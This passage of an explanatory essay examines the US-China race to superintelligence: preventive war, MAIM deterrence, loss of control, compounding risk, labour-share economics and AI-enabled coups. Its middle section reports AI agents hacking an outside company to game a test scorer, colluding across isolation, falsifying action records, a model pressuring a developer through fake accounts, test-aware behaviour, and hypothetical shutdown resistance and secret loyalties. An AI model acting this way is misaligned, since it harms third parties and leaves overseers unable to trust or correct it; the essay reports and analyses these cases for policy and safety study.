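The rival may act before it knows what the winner intends. In a security dilemma, steps that one country takes for its own safety look threatening to another, which responds in kind. A country that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack before that happens. Political scientists call this a preventive attack, one meant to weaken a rival before a feared threat develops.

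Karl Mueller, writing in the RAND collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI. Even if Fearon is right that a disarming strike is a fantasy, a frightened government might attack data centres to prevent one. The attack could involve missiles, hacking, sabotage or the assassination of researchers. The leading country might also strike to keep its advantage.

Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the runners-up regularly resorted to direct military conflict. This shows that the players found the logic convincing, but it is weaker evidence of what real governments would do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns more specifically that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

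China also has reasons not to attack. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might let the United States reach AGI first, learn from its work through espionage and try to put the technology to better use. An attack would then destroy the research they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition rather than an approaching moment of profound disadvantage.

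### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing depends on two premises that also make racing extremely dangerous. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. If both are true, China has good reason to see an American project as a threat to its existence and to stop it by force before it succeeds.

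Better security could stop China from keeping pace by spying on the project and copying its work, but China may then decide to attack.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing and the United States would not need to hurry. The United States might hide its progress, but a project of that size would show up in energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Or China might hold back from war because it expected to win the race, but the race would then be dangerously close and the Americans would have no time to spare for safety. Even a project that avoided war could end in loss of control over the AI or in a dangerous concentration of power at home.

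The argument about Chinese ignorance is the weakest of the three. China might underrate superintelligence now and change its mind in two years, so an American government could want to be far ahead by then. But that plan would work only if Chinese analysts overlooked what American executives say in essays and interviews.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so holding back is better whenever p is above one-ninth, or about 11 percent.

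This low threshold depends on assuming that winning alone is worth only 2 points. If it were worth 9, the threshold would rise to 50 percent. Someone who expects the United States to avoid war and keep control of its superintelligence would choose a number closer to 9, and could reasonably reject the conclusion. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a rational United States would race because it sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't. Their argument for restraint therefore depends on each country being able to check reliably what the other is doing.

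Together, the trap and Fearon's argument weaken the military case for racing. A nuclear power can bear coming second if nuclear deterrents survive, and if they don't, trying to come first may provoke an attack before anyone wins. A country still has reason to keep its conventional forces competitive, but that requires staying near the frontier and adopting AI well, not reaching superintelligence first.

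### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of attack to keep the peace. They called the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack because each could destroy the other in return. MAIM would work roughly as follows:

1. A country learns that its rival is close to an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research.
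2. It decides that it can't afford to wait. The rival could use superintelligence to dominate it, or could lose control of the system and endanger everyone.
3. It threatens to sabotage the project and demands inspections or other evidence of restraint.
4. If the rival carries on, it escalates from secretly damaging training runs to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres.
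5. The rival expects all this and avoids the most threatening projects in the first place. Over time, agreed inspections replace much of the spying and sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise that the threat is to act before superintelligence exists, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. They think AI projects are vulnerable enough for this threat to work, because frontier data centres are so large and hot that they are hard to put underground, and most laboratories have lax security.

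Critics doubt that a country would know when to act. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argues that fully automated research is the latest point a country could set as its threshold for acting. If an intelligence explosion took days or weeks, a rival might not notice in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections suggest it would take months to years.

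A slower process lets the developer advance in steps too small to justify an attack, a problem Abecassis calls "salami slicing." Claude does some of Anthropic's coding, for example, and it is hard to say what percentage should alarm China. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that countries will find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's supporters assume. Abecassis also finds the reasoning circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to win access for inspectors, but a country may need inspectors to know when to make the threat.

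Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. The comparison is imperfect because an intelligence recursion could begin unseen inside a data centre, whereas everyone would notice a national blackout.

Sabotage may also achieve too little. Abecassis points out that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges within its reach. AI developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, sabotage slowed both countries' projects but didn't stop them. The threat of a delay would do little to deter a country seeking world domination, so he expects the threats to spread to targets outside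 AI, where the risk of a wider war is greater.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether the threat of sabotage would change a rival's decision. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a country that stops its programme loses essentially the same thing as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threats should target the riskiest methods, so a country could continue with safer ones. They add that a country that insisted on the risky methods would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down.

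The attacker also risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that under its 2018 nuclear policy, the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the uncertain risk of American domination to the risk of a nuclear response. Most governments also regard training an AI model as normal and a missile strike on a data centre as outrageous, so a threat to carry out such a strike might look like a bluff.

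Mazarr fears that MAIM would leave each side studying the other's research almost obsessively and ready to attack on ambiguous evidence, in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the danger comes from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are partly right, because a government that fears domination could order an attack without a published doctrine. But a doctrine that makes such attacks seem legitimate could make them more likely.

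The critics disagree about what to do instead. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Both are easier to observe than a research programme, but enforcing limits on them would delay some of AI's benefits. Mazarr would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and have each disperse and protect its own infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour making AI infrastructure more resilient.

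Mazarr argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires AI projects to remain easy to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja see heavy protection as a possible escalation, since it removes a rival's means of stopping a bid for dominance. Protection should calm both sides if AI progress is gradual and uneven, as Mazarr expects. But if a sudden intelligence explosion is possible, a frightened rival would want to destroy a heavily protected project before the protection was finished.

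## Losing control of the system that wins

The winner gets the economic and military benefits of advanced AI only if it can control the system it has built. A government can't use an AI weapons designer that ignores its orders, and a company can't safely sell the services of a system it can't restrain. If the winner loses control, its rival is no better off for having come second, because a system that nobody can shut down could spread beyond the country where it was built.

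### Why developers may not get what they ask for

Developers can't write down everything they want an AI system to do, so they train it partly by reinforcement learning. The system tries many actions, and training makes it more likely to repeat the ones that earn high rewards. The reward is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. If a company rewards a customer-service agent for every complaint it closes, the agent may learn to close complaints without solving the customers' problems.

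Ratings from people have the same weakness. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that getting an AI to produce answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended".

A system can also behave well for the wrong reasons. A system that aims to help its users will act the same as one that aims only for a high score, as long as the graders catch every shortcut. Training rewards what a system does, but its reasons remain largely unknown, so the difference may appear only in a situation the training didn't cover.

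Tests don't settle whether a system will stay under human control, because frontier systems can often recognise a test and sometimes change their behaviour to suit it. A good result may therefore reveal little about how a system behaves when it isn't being tested.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Dung, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Matthew Rendall, explains why such failures would matter more in a superintelligence. A superintelligence would not need to be hostile or conscious to be dangerous. More resources would help it achieve almost any aim, and a shutdown would end its chances of doing so. It would therefore have reason to prevent a shutdown, and might do so by copying itself elsewhere or persuading people to leave it running. People would have to find the problem before the system became superintelligent, but a deceptive system would have reason to hide it until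 then.

Some philosophers expect a sufficiently intelligent system to work out what is right. Rendall and his co-authors reply that this view of morality is contested, and that a system could know what was right without acting on it. Fearon, who argued that nuclear deterrents would survive AGI, doubts that anyone can usefully define something nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and his co-authors answer that a threat can be both hard to imagine and likely, as viruses were before modern medicine.

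That is a good reason not to dismiss the danger, but it doesn't show how large the danger is. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 percent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, but such surveys record informed opinion about systems nobody had built.

### Three dangers, one of them shared

Rendall and his co-authors argue that a race to superintelligence exposes a country to three dangers. It may be overtaken, since at most one country can win. It may end up in a war, possibly one started by a preventive attack. Or someone may build a superintelligence that no one controls. Earlier arms races carried the first two dangers, but the third is new.

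Racing can lower a country's chance of coming second by raising its rival's. It can't protect anyone from loss of control, and it probably makes that more likely, because competition leaves less time for safety work. If China overtook the United States, the United States could still bargain with the Chinese government and would still have a nuclear arsenal to deter it. Neither country could count on bargaining with or deterring an uncontrolled superintelligence.

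Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed the MAIM arrangement, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival. People in countries that never joined the race would bear the same risk.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite lesson in 2024. He argued that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on alignment, whereas a country with a rival close behind could not. A lead does give its holder room to slow down, but the holder has to recognise when to do so and then give up some of the advantage it raced for. Rendall and his co-authors doubt that Washington would do this. They add that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would let the United States get that far without attacking.

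### What happened when agents got loose in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, is the best-documented case of AI agents pursuing a goal their developer didn't intend. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

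OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking skill. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs were impossible to break into by the permitted method. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They broke into Hugging Face, a company with no part in the test, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

The agents' behaviour as a group was more surprising. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds and unethical, but joined in because it would help the other agents. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. About 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false records of the agents' actions, all apparently small trials. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wrote about deceiving the scorer, not people.

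The investigators couldn't establish why the agents behaved like this. They had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, none of which covered how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of the behaviour.

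The investigators also had no access to the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 percent, to analyze the transcripts. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed any.

Experts disagree about what the attack means. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last. Amodei argued that a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers.

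Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between the AI safety community, which has largely seen the incidents as a crisis for alignment, and the cybersecurity community. The two diagnoses lead to different remedies. Better isolation would prevent many such accidents, and companies can improve it now, but it wouldn't change what the agents do when it fails.

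According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens more similar incidents across all the major AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration connected them to the internet.

Anthropic at first described these cases as closer to operational failures, but after closer study it blamed the models' recklessness and biased reasoning that led them to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers replayed the episode with stronger signs that the surroundings were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

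An internal research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. But in most replays it continued the attack, so its good behaviour may have been luck.

Anthropic's findings were in some ways less alarming than those at OpenAI. It found no coordination between agents, no concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, although it used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged.

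The lack of concealment applies only to those four cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used false identities to pressure a real software developer.

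Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, and its tests before release had shown no sign of misalignment this severe. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took a severely harmful action about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. But they did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the result may not carry over to real systems.

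According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise when they are being tested. This matters because a model that behaves well only when tested could become more dangerous as its test results improve.

### Low risk, but for a reason that may not last

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The rating covered its models as of mid-July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and that severe misalignment across all situations was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It conceded that the models might recognise tests more often than the company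 believed.

METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought Anthropic's evidence fell well short of ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

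Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't examine the models or the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions.

METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risks of automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found that the risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

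Weak capabilities protect against loss of control, but a race removes that protection by making systems more capable. A developer that relies on it needs new grounds for confidence each time it builds a more capable model.

### More developers, more chances to fail

Even careful developers create a larger risk together than each does alone. Suppose three developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The probability that all three avoid one is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.857, so the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 14 percent. For n developers that each have an independent risk p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

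| Developers and their individual risks | Chance that at least one causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One at 5% | 5% |
| Three at 5% | 14.3% |
| Two at 5%, one at zero | 9.8% |
| Two at 1%, one at 20% | 21.6% |
| Three at 1% | 3.0% |

If one developer makes itself perfectly safe while two others remain at 5 percent, the total risk falls by only about a third. In the fourth row, nearly all the danger comes from one reckless company, however careful the others are. Rendall and his co-authors connect this problem to the "unilateralist's curse". Developers will disagree about what is safe, and if each acts on its own judgement, the least cautious one decides the outcome for everybody.

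Independence is a strong assumption, because developers copy one another's methods and may share the same hidden flaw. If all three would fail in exactly the same circumstances, the total risk would be 5 percent rather than 14. But if they did fail, nobody would have a well-aligned system to help contain the others.

The calculation also assumes that all three developers build their systems. If the first to succeed could stop the others, only its own 5 percent risk would count. This is the most coherent safety argument for wanting a careful developer to win, but it requires dominance that nuclear-armed rivals have strong reasons to resist.

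But each developer builds more than one system. If all three each built four generations of models, and every model carried an independent 5 percent risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 46 percent. Real risks would change between generations, but a risk that seems tolerable for one model can become too high when it is repeated.

### How small the risk could become

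Optimists reply that these percentages depend on what developers choose to do. If careful work cut each developer's risk to 0.1 percent, the combined risk from three developers would be only about 0.3 percent. Rendall and his co-authors themselves say catastrophe is not inevitable.

There is some evidence that careful work helps. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) judged most language models at the time "pretty well aligned", though he was very worried about future ones. He wrote this before the incidents of 2026. Anthropic later found that biased reasoning had generally declined across its released models, and that adding alignment exercises to training reduced it further.

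Amodei thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models than from those of 2023, which couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares slowing down then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is why he expects an extra year or two to be so valuable now. His optimism therefore depends on developers taking that time instead of racing.

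Paul Christiano is much more pessimistic. He helped invent the technique of training AI on human ratings, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he meant a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and even a president would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person facing the US military.

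A week later, Christiano estimated the risk of an AI takeover on a podcast, speaking as a private citizen. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he thought the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports an estimate of almost 50 percent over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps.

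A risk of 10 percent in the first year and 50 percent over three would imply about 25 percent in each of the other two years. The comparison is rough because the two estimates rest on different assumptions about what companies will do, but Christiano seems to expect the danger to grow quickly. These are one expert's judgements, with no record of past takeovers to check them against. They are still worth taking seriously because he has spent years working on alignment and has seen both its successes and its failures.

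Christiano and Amodei agree that the risk depends on choices. They seem to differ more about how close researchers are to a solution. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks better grading in training will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Several approaches together could do better, unless they fail for the same reason.

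Christiano hopes that AI systems will work out the rest during the intelligence explosion. People would then have to judge solutions proposed by systems that might themselves be misaligned, and in a race they would have very little time to do it.

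## Economic disruption and concentrated power in the winning country

A country could win the race to advanced AI, keep its AI under control and still leave many of its people worse off. AI can raise national income while shifting much of it from workers to the owners of companies and machines. It can also shift political power towards whoever runs the AI systems.

### How output can rise while wages fall

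Economists divide national income into labour's share, which goes to workers as pay, and capital's share, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and companies. Suppose output is 100 and labour's share is 60 percent, so workers earn 60 and owners earn 40. Now suppose AI doubles output to 200, but labour's share falls to 20 percent. Workers then earn 40, a third less, while owners earn 160, four times as much. Workers would have needed a share of at least 30 percent to avoid a loss. Anthropic (2026) mentions economic models with a similar result, in which output doubles but wages collapse.

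The share falls because AI and workers compete for the same tasks. If AI can review a contract for $5, few employers will pay a lawyer $200 to do it. The lawyer can accept less money or look for work AI can't do, probably alongside many other displaced lawyers. Meanwhile, cheap contract reviews make the economy more productive, so output rises.

Automation also helps people whose work AI can't do. If AI makes designs and paperwork cheaper, developers may put up more buildings and need more electricians. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) shows that the balance between the two effects depends on how easily AI can replace labour. In its model, more AI always raises output per worker. Wages fall if AI is a perfect substitute for labour. If AI is a moderately good substitute, which the paper describes as the realistic case, wages rise but more slowly than output, so labour's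 share of income falls even though the average worker is better off.

*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with an independent model. It assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output). Under those assumptions, the labour share of income that maximises wages depends only on capital per worker. If the actual share is above that level, more automation raises average wages while reducing labour's share. The American share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, and the paper estimates that average wages would still rise if it fell further.

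This result is reassuring about the average, but less so about inequality, because few people own much capital. It also assumes competition, and might not hold if one company won the AI race decisively enough to charge monopoly prices.

### Scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, models three scenarios for the US economy up to 2030. The scenarios are illustrations and have no probabilities attached. The paper divides workers into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs, about 62 percent of employment) and all others, and assumes that AI affects only the first group. In the model, people who lose cognitive jobs have to search for new work, mostly in the second group, and this takes time.

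| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
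| Wages in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the economy is growing by more than 15 percent a year by 2030, but almost all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Capital income is 81 percent higher than it would have been without AI, and total labour income is only 0.5 percent higher. Electricians and builders do very well, while the combined pay of cognitive occupations falls by 31 percent.

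These results depend heavily on how quickly the economy can add capital, such as chips and data centres. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1 percent rise in the price of renting capital leads to 3 percent more of it. If it led to only 1 percent more, average wages in the extreme scenario would be 9.2 percent lower than without AI, instead of 9.7 percent higher. If unlimited capital were available at the old price, wages would be 30 percent higher. When capital is scarce, its owners keep more of the gain. Since data centres and power plants take time to build, the same AI progress in fewer years would probably be worse for workers.

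Unemployment depends on how fast wages adjust. If cognitive wages could fall freely in the extreme scenario, they would end up 42 percent lower than without AI, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages barely adjusted, 24 percent would be unemployed, while those who kept their jobs would keep their full wages.

Workers who lose income to AI could be harder to compensate if the AI is mediocre than if it is excellent. Korinek and colleagues describe a case in which AI replaces many workers but improves productivity only moderately, and capital is scarce. GDP is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but restoring cognitive workers' income would take 84 percent of that gain. In the extreme scenario, it would take a little over a third of the gain.

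The model leaves out some important dangers. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that it doesn't account for whether people who lose their incomes could still afford what the economy produces. It also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which could erase the electricians' gains. And it can't produce an explosion in AI-driven research, which is what would make a short lead valuable. The extreme scenario is therefore far from the worst case for a country that wins the race to superintelligence.

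### What has happened to jobs so far

Mass displacement of workers hasn't happened yet. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Unemployment still fell to 4.0 percent because about 178,000 people left the labour force. Hourly pay rose 3 percent over the year, while prices rose 3.7 percent. These figures don't isolate the effect of AI, and investment in AI helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs.

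More detailed data show a similar pattern for most workers. In July, Fortune (2026) reported an analysis by Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist who also worked on the scenarios. He found that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often use Claude to automate than among other workers.

Young workers are the main exception. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from the payroll company ADP to compare occupations with high and low exposure to AI. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed group was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other group, up from a gap of 15 percent a year earlier.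 Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the change came mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. The gap persists when they exclude technology firms, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of it appeared before generative AI was widely used.

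Labour's share of income has also fallen. According to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, the official measure was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. It had been 63.9 percent in early 2000, so the decline began long before ChatGPT. (The official measure differs from the conventional 60 percent that Korinek and colleagues use as a starting point.)

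The calm so far is weak evidence about which of the three scenarios is coming, because they all start from the same conditions in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027.

### Bottlenecks and slow adoption

The strongest reason to expect a softer shock is that people may remain essential for some tasks. If a hospital can use AI to diagnose patients instantly but still needs nurses, the nurses become the bottleneck and can demand higher pay. More of the income generally goes to whatever is scarce. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models this case and finds that inequality rises at first, then falls back towards its earlier level as AI becomes abundant. But if AI can do all the essential tasks, physical capital such as compute and robots becomes the bottleneck, and the income goes to its owners instead.

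Adoption also takes time. In early 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing up to 90 percent of code within six to nine months. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, judged that this had largely come true at Anthropic, but that the figure at most other businesses was about 20 to 40 percent. Amodei expects slow adoption to limit the damage, but he still forecasts the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

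A country in a race can't easily rely on slow adoption to give workers time to adjust, because a government that wants to win the economic contest will push companies to adopt AI quickly. The policies most likely to produce an economic lead are also the most likely to displace workers before new jobs appear.

### When institutions stop needing people

People who lose their income can also lose political influence. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need staff. If these people strike, resign or refuse orders, leaders have to take notice. As AI takes over their roles, leaders can ignore them with less risk.

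This can happen without anyone planning it. A tax office automates its casework because AI is cheaper, and an army buys drones because they save soldiers' lives. Companies that refuse to automate lose business to those that do. The companies that profit can then spend more on lobbying and media, which may lead to laws that favour more automation. Solving alignment in the usual sense would not prevent this outcome, because each AI system might be doing exactly what its owner asked.

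Oil-rich countries offer a partial precedent, because a government that lives on oil revenue depends less on its citizens' consent. *Resolving the automation paradox* raises the same worry about income from automation. But Norway, which had already built strong institutions, remained a democracy after it found oil. Retired people do little paid work but still have considerable influence in most democracies because they vote.

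These examples make gradual disempowerment look avoidable, but neither is close to a society that needs hardly anyone's work. Pensioners live among millions of workers who expect to become pensioners themselves. If AI did nearly all the work, including policing and defence, people would depend on voting rights they could no longer defend by refusing to work.

### A seizure of power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine a faster and more deliberate danger. People who want to seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and soldiers and officials sometimes refuse. AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

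- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Someone inside a developer could give its systems a secret loyalty, which might pass to later systems as AI takes over the work of building its successors.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

Successful alignment could increase the risk from concentrated power, because a system that reliably obeys its owner would also obey an owner who wanted to overthrow the government, unless its developer had trained it to refuse. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that an automated drone army could carry out unlawful orders that human soldiers would object to. He doesn't think it would be safe to entrust the most powerful AI entirely to either governments or companies, and notes that the British East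 India Company took on some of the functions of a state.

Close competition between AI companies currently gives some protection against a plot to seize power. If several companies have similar systems, none has exclusive access to the best AI, and the others could help expose or resist a plot. A decisive win would end that protection. A government would also end it by merging the leading companies into one secret project to beat a foreign rival. A handful of officials might then control the best AI in the country with little outside scrutiny.

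Secrecy is already a problem on a smaller scale. According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Trump administration created a secret, de facto licensing system for frontier models during 2026. The think tank and many other organisations want the government to make it public. Licensing can improve safety, but courts and legislators can't easily check for favouritism when they haven't seen the rules.

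Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, audit it for secret loyalties and give several independent bodies access to the strongest systems. Amodei would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and have courts and legislatures oversee their use elsewhere. He also wants anyone facing government action to have access to AI as good as the government's. Such rules would be much easier to adopt before anyone has enough power to ignore them.

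### Sharing the gains

In the example at the start, an extra tax of 12.5 percent on capital income would raise 20 and bring workers back to 60. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, protecting the incomes of cognitive workers would cost about 9 percent of GDP, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined. An economy that had grown by a third could afford even a programme that large. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes this point in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), saying that "policymakers should get ready to spend".

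For temporary job displacement, Amodei proposes wage insurance, which would cover the difference when people have to take lower-paid jobs, and tax incentives for employers to keep staff. If demand for labour fell permanently, taxes on AI companies or capital gains could fund a basic income. He also suggests universal capital accounts, which would give everyone some investments.

A public fund that owned an eighth of the country's capital would earn the same 20 as the tax in the example, and could divide it among all citizens, much as Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2021 Sam Altman proposed a fund that would collect 2.5 percent of large companies' market value each year in shares. Governments could build up a stake like this more cheaply before an AI boom than after it, when share prices would already reflect the expected profits.

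Under public ownership, however, a government that depends on dividends from AI companies has less reason to regulate them, and one that also controls the voting shares gains direct power over the technology. An independent fund that held non-voting shares and paid its income directly to citizens would reduce both problems. Philanthropy avoids them but gives citizens no right to the money. Kahn reports that Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth.

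The bigger obstacle is time. Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act, and the extreme scenario unfolds in about three. Congress can move faster in an emergency. In 2020 it approved payments to most American households within weeks of the first pandemic lockdowns. But those payments were temporary, and the government borrowed the money. Permanent taxes on powerful companies would meet far more opposition, especially if the companies could argue that any new burden would let China win the race.

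### What depends on speed

Much of the unemployment in the extreme scenario results from the speed at which cognitive employment falls. It drops by 21.5 percent in about three and a half years, or roughly 6 percentage points a year. Spread over 20 years, the same fall would be about one point a year. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5 percent of workers retire each year, so employers could make the slower adjustment without dismissing anyone. Young people would still find fewer openings, but they could train for other work.

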